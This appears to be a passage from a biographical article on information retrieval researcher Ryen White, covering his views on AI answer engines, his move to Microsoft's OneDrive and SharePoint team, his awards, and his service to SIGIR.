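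White discussed the consequences in the Communications of the ACM article *Answer Engines Redefine Search*. Search engines traditionally show a short ranked list because people can read only so much. An agent could process thousands or millions of documents and might not need a ranking. "Human usage of search engines may have reached its peak," he said, because agents increasingly do the searching.

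This goes further than his 2024 article, in which he called agents a complement to search engines. The two views are compatible if search engines continue mainly to supply information to agents, but people would then do much less on results pages, the part of search White had studied most.

Later events have supported some of his expectations. In the article based on his keynote, he expected more pages to combine search results with generated answers. Google launched such a feature, AI Overviews, in May 2024. According to figures from the marketing company Semrush, reported in Communications of the ACM, these summaries appeared for nearly 20% of Google queries in May 2025, up from 6% in January. By the middle of that year they had more than two billion monthly users.

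White expected agents to cite their sources and so send readers back to the people who wrote them, but few readers have followed such links so far. The Pew Research Center found that only 1% of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked a link in it, and that 26% ended their browsing session after such a page. In the first quarter of 2025, AI search engines supplied 0.04% of publishers' outside traffic, compared with 85% from Google's ordinary search, according to TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access. White also warned of a "paradox of reuse", in which fewer visits to websites lead people to publish less, leaving later models with poorer material to learn from. These figures support the first step, the loss of visits, but do not show whether people are publishing less or whether later models are worse as a result.

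### OneDrive and SharePoint

White has left the Redmond lab for OneDrive and SharePoint, although Mesh and other profiles still list his lab posts as current. Microsoft has given no date for the move. A company page still listed his lab titles in July 2024. By early November 2025, Communications of the ACM was describing him as a vice president of applied science at Microsoft Research, so he may have received the new title before he changed divisions, or the magazine may have had the wrong affiliation. By September 2026, Microsoft's page for the *Task Intelligence* talk gave his title as "Distinguished Scientist & VP".

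The new job returned White to applied science and to a problem he had raised in 2024. He had imagined people asking an agent what mattered in a company meeting they had missed, or asking it to write to a client about a quote in an attached document. An agent needs access to the right files to do either, and many organizations keep theirs in OneDrive and SharePoint. The agent also has to protect private material, which White had named as a condition for personal agents.

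According to Microsoft's *ODSP Applied Science*, the team wants to turn OneDrive and SharePoint into a store of knowledge that AI systems can use, to support Microsoft's Copilot strategy. It works on better retrieval-augmented generation and on "proactive knowledge mining", which presumably means extracting useful information from files before anyone asks for it. It also works on ways to evaluate AI systems, artificial data for training and testing them, and AI features for photographs. Its applied scientists and machine learning engineers work in small groups and collaborate with Microsoft Research. These are stated aims and do not show how much of the work has reached users.

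The services have become more prominent in Microsoft's plans. Before its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft (2026) promoted SharePoint and OneDrive as "the knowledge platform for Copilot and agents". White's staff page lists his team in the Experiences and Devices division, whose head, Rajesh Jha, announced his retirement in 2026. CRN's *Microsoft's Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives* said that four of Jha's direct reports would report to Nadella.

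White has continued to publish. Microsoft lists him as the last of six authors, including Paul Thomas and Nick Craswell, on "Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval", a paper for the July 2026 SIGIR conference. He was also the last of four authors on a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. He was the fourth of five authors on a May 2026 paper with Suman Nath, who led the action engines article, and Chirag Shah, who was first author on *Taking Search to Task*.

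## Honours and service to the research community

White's honours run from an undergraduate prize in 2001 to fellowships and academy memberships in the 2020s. A committee of other researchers usually picks the winners from nominations, so an honour depends partly on whether a colleague nominates the researcher. White has also helped to honour other researchers, and he helped to create one of the academies that later elected him.

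The table combines the awards that Microsoft had listed by about 2016 with later ones.

| Year | Honour | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Prize for best undergraduate computing thesis | University of Glasgow, with Unisys |
| 2003 | Best paper | INTERACT conference |
| 2004 | Best student paper | European Conference on Information Retrieval |
| 2005 | Distinguished Dissertation Award | British Computer Society and Conference of Professors and Heads of Computing |
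| 2007 | Best paper | SIGIR conference |
| 2010 | Best paper | SIGIR conference |
| 2010 | Best article of the year | *Journal of the American Society for Information Science and Technology* |
| 2011 | Best paper | SIGCHI conference |
| 2013 | Best paper | SIGIR conference |
| 2014 | Best paper | Conference on Information and Knowledge Management |
| 2014 | Karen Spärck Jones Award | British Computer Society |
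| 2015 | Best student paper | Conference on Information and Knowledge Management |
| 2016 | Best student paper | Conference on User Modeling, Adaptation and Personalization |
| 2016 | Editors' Choice Award | *Journal of Biomedical Informatics* |
| 2016 | Fellow | British Computer Society |
| 2017 | Best Information Science Book Award | Association for Information Science and Technology |
| 2021 | Fellow | Association for Computing Machinery |
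| 2022 | Tony Kent Strix Award | UK electronic information Group |
| 2022 | Test of Time Award | SIGIR |
| 2023 | Test of Time Award | SIGIR |
| 2023 | Member of the SIGIR Academy | SIGIR |
| 2024 | Member of the SIGCHI Academy | SIGCHI |
| 2027 | Fellow, according to an online encyclopedia entry | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |

### Prizes and fellowships

White won the 2005 award for his thesis on implicit feedback. The award recognized the best computer science PhD in the United Kingdom for 2004/2005, according to Microsoft Research's *Implicit Feedback*.

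The British Computer Society's specialist group on information retrieval (BCS IRSG) gives the Karen Spärck Jones Award, named after a British computer scientist who showed that a word is more useful for finding documents when few documents contain it. According to BCS IRSG's *Karen Spärck Jones (KSJ) Award*, a committee calls for nominations, and the winner gives a keynote at the European Conference on Information Retrieval. The 2014 citation credits White with "novel and creative analyses" of how searchers behave, and with using them to build models and applications that improve search. White worked for Microsoft, whose name was then part of the award's full title, presumably because the company sponsored it. But BCS's list of winners shows that the 2010, 2012 and 2013 winners worked at Yahoo! and two American universities.

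In 2017 the Association for Information Science and Technology chose *Interactions with Search Systems* as the year's best information science book.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), SIGIR's parent body, made White a Fellow in its class of 2021. It cited his contributions to information retrieval, human-computer interaction and computational health, which in his case mostly means using search data to study illness. The ACM announced the 71 new Fellows, four of them Microsoft researchers, in January 2022 and described the grade as recognizing the top 1% of its members (ACM, 2022). A candidate needs a nominator and five endorsements, and the selection committee cannot nominate anyone. According to advice for nominators in Communications of the ACM, when a deserving person is not a Fellow, it is most likely because nobody nominated them.

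White won the Tony Kent Strix Award in 2022 for his contributions to information retrieval research. The UK electronic information Group hosts the award's annual lecture with three partners, including the British Computer Society's retrieval group, according to BCS IRSG's *Tony Kent Strix Award 2022 lectures*.

Two years later White joined the academy of SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction. Microsoft Research reported that SIGCHI had recognized his "significant and sustained contributions" to the field, including work with many collaborators that improved search systems and helped with problems in society. He had won a best-paper award at SIGCHI's main conference in 2011.

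An online encyclopedia entry, citing an IEEE announcement, says that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has named White a Fellow in its class of 2027. Nominations for that class closed on 7 February 2026, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Fellows*. The IEEE Solid-State Circuits Society's *IEEE Fellows Program* states that the IEEE's board can confer the grade on no more than one in a thousand voting members each year.

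### Award-winning papers

White has won the SIGIR conference's annual best paper award three times, more than anyone else on ACM SIGIR's list of winners, which runs from 1996 to 2025.

The first winner, in 2007, was "Studying the Use of Popular Destinations to Enhance Web Search Interaction", which White wrote with Mikhail Bilenko and Silviu Cucerzan. It found that people did better on exploratory tasks when the results page also linked to websites where earlier searchers with similar needs had ended up. In 2010 White and Jeff Huang won with "Assessing the Scenic Route", which found that the whole trail of pages people follow after clicking a search result was often more useful to them than the page at its start or end. The third winner, "Beliefs and Biases in Web Search" (2013), found that search engines favour pages reporting that a treatment works. The committee praised its combination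 of methods.

Unlike best-paper awards, the SIGIR Test of Time Award recognises work that people have had time to use. It considers full papers from SIGIR conferences held 10 to 12 years earlier. According to ACM SIGIR's *SIGIR Test of Time Award*, the judges are past programme chairs, and they look for lasting influence inside or outside the field.

The 2022 award went to "Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization", a 2012 paper with Paul Bennett as first author and White as second of seven. The team compared personalizing search results using a person's behaviour over months with using their behaviour in the past few minutes. Older behaviour helped most at the start of a session, recent behaviour mattered more as the session went on, and using both worked better than using either alone.

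*Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, which White wrote alone, won in 2023. Both papers therefore won in the first year they were eligible. In ACM SIGIR's *Test of Time Award Winners*, which covers 2014 to 2025, the 2013 paper is the only winner that had also won best paper at its conference.

White was one of SIGIR's three awards chairs when the 2012 paper won. Another chair, Hannah Bast, led the judging. Dietz (2022) names the committee's seven active members in *ACM SIG IR Annual Business Meeting 2022*, and White is not among them.

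Several of the other prizes in the table were for joint work. Student paper awards usually go to papers led by students, so White was presumably a senior co-author of the 2015 and 2016 winners. The Editors' Choice Award was for volume 59 of the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*, which contained a paper by White and seven colleagues on finding drug side effects in search logs.

### The SIGIR Academy

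White set up the SIGIR Academy with Bast and Gianluca Demartini and became the founding chair of its selection committee. He explained in Virginia Tech's *Edward Fox honored as inaugural inductee in ACM SIGIR Academy* that they wanted to recognize more people and more kinds of contribution. Existing honours mostly rewarded research, while the Academy would also reward innovation in industry and service to the field.

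The Academy announced 25 members in 2021. Twenty qualified because they were already ACM Fellows or had won the Salton Award, SIGIR's prize for lifetime achievement. They included van Rijsbergen, one of White's doctoral supervisors, and Marti Hearst, who had organized the 2007 workshop on exploratory search with White. The other five were James Allan, Jamie Callan, Noriko Kando, Diane Kelly and Alistair Moffat. Starting with established researchers gave the Academy immediate standing but at first did little for the people White had said it was meant to reach.

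ACM SIGIR's *SIGIR Academy* lists four criteria: cumulative contributions, impact on the field, influence on other people's work and reasonably active participation in SIGIR. A nomination consists of a résumé, a case of no more than one page and the names of two endorsers. People may nominate themselves, and unsuccessful nominations remain under consideration in later years.

White became a member in 2023, alongside Nick Craswell, Nicola Ferro, Jimmy Lin, Tetsuya Sakai and Yiming Yang. By then Moffat was the non-voting chair of the selection committee. Moffat's term covered 2023 and 2024, so White's own term as chair had probably ended in 2022.

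SIGIR's policy is to publish the names of the selection committee, but its description of the Academy lists only the 2024 committee. Members serve for two years. Charles Clarke, Susan Dumais, Diane Kelly and Maarten de Rijke had terms ending in 2024, so they probably helped to choose the 2023 class as well. Dumais co-wrote the 2012 paper that won the Test of Time Award.

The Academy's conflict-of-interest rules bar committee members and the chair from being candidates while they serve. Committee members may not nominate or endorse anyone, and nobody may lobby them, even informally. The rules do not cover whether a member should abstain when a candidate is a colleague or co-author. Dietz reported that ACM's general conflict-of-interest policy would apply to SIGIR's early career awards. It presumably applies to the Academy too, since election counts as an official ACM award.

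White was SIGIR's vice chair when the Academy elected him. The rules do not exclude SIGIR's officers, and there is no sign that anyone broke them in his case. He was not the first officer to join, as Kelly was on SIGIR's executive committee as past chair when she entered in 2021. White was already an ACM Fellow, which would have been enough to qualify him under the standard used for the first 20 members.

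At the 2023 SIGIR conference in Taipei, White was a new member of the SIGIR Academy, received a Test of Time Award and gave a keynote. He was also SIGIR's vice chair at the time. Because these honours came from one organization in one year, they are less independent than the same number from separate bodies would be. But SIGIR had only about 850 members in 2022, and in a field that small, the people who run the organization are often the ones whose work their colleagues most admire.

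### Running conferences, journals and SIGIR

White's service to the field grew out of his interest in bringing retrieval and interface researchers together. From 2008 to 2013 he co-organized a symposium on human-computer interaction and information retrieval. He then co-founded the Conference on Human Information Interaction and Retrieval (CHIIR), which gave the subject its own regular conference under SIGIR. He was the first chair of CHIIR's steering committee.

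He was also a programme chair of SIGIR in 2017 and of the Web Conference in 2019. A programme chair organizes the review of submitted papers, settles disagreements among reviewers and makes the final decisions on which to accept. Selective conferences reject most submissions. SIGIR, for example, accepted 20% of full research papers in 2022.

An editor-in-chief has similar power over a journal, but year-round, passing submissions to other editors, who find reviewers, and taking final responsibility for what the journal publishes. White is editor-in-chief of *ACM Transactions on the Web*. The online encyclopedia entry that lists his IEEE fellowship also lists him as editor-in-chief of *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, which published his cyberchondria study with Horvitz in 2009. He had been on the editorial boards of both journals by about 2016.

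White was vice chair of SIGIR from July 2022 to the end of June 2025, with Vanessa Murdock as chair. At the start of the term, the executive committee had $1.36 million to underwrite conferences and support other projects. It planned to make attendance and leadership more diverse, improve conferences for people who could not travel, and build links with other fields. Yi Zhang succeeded White as vice chair. Mitra recorded that the new chair thanked the outgoing committee at the 2025 conference in Padua.

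Because the committee shared these aims, White's own priorities are easier to see in SIGIR Futures, a programme he founded. White writes in *All posts by Ryen White* that it supports ambitious events and grassroots projects that SIGIR members propose and run. Like the Academy, it was meant to widen what SIGIR supports, but it backs future work.

White has kept ties with universities while working at Microsoft. He is an affiliate professor at the University of Washington, in both the Information School and the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering. He was a visiting doctoral researcher at the Information School in the autumn of 2003. In Scotland, he is a visiting professor at the University of Strathclyde and at the University of Glasgow, where he took both his degrees.
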